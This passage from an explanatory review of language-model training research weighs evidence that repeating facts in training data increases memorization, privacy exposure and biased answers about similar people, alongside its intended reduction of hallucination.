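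The experiment measured preferences, not how many answers became wrong. It also trained only the last four layers of existing models for two epochs, and the effect may be different when the same sentences appear in ordinary pretraining.

Tong and colleagues could link such associations to errors in questions about real scientists, but could not link the associations to measured training frequencies. They took 91 questions that Llama 3.1 8B had answered wrongly, each containing two strong cues that pointed to different people. In repeated attempts, the model gave the right name 37.9% of the time. Blanking out the cue that favored the wrong person raised this to 52.4%, while blanking out unrelated words of the same length left it at 38.0%.

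Strong associations were just as common in questions that the model answered correctly. An association causes an error only when it favors the wrong answer and outweighs the rest of the prompt. A developer who repeats facts about one physicist could therefore improve the model's answers about that physicist while causing errors about a similar one whose facts are repeated less.

### Evidence from deliberate repetition

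Shilov and colleagues and Wei and colleagues inserted repeated text on purpose, so their experiments are evidence that repetition itself increases memorization, rather than some other property of text that recurs on the web. Tong and colleagues' experiment is similar evidence that repetition increases biased preferences. But these researchers inserted text to study the side effects, not to reduce hallucination, so they did not measure the benefit and the harm in the same model.

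In the trials that aimed to reduce hallucination, the side effects are mostly inferred. Miao and Kearns warn that selective upweighting may bias a model toward the repeated facts, but they mainly measured hallucination, accuracy and miscalibration. The risk that rewriting makes private facts easier to obtain is also inferred. Ramesh and colleagues showed that limiting the influence of each example to protect privacy makes a model less accurate, but this does not establish how much privacy is lost by repeating an example.

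The risk also depends on how long training lasts. Miao and Kearns repeated their chosen biographies ten times each, and passages with about ten copies in GPT-Neo's training data were seldom extractable. But every further epoch adds ten more exposures to each repeated biography and only one to each of the others.
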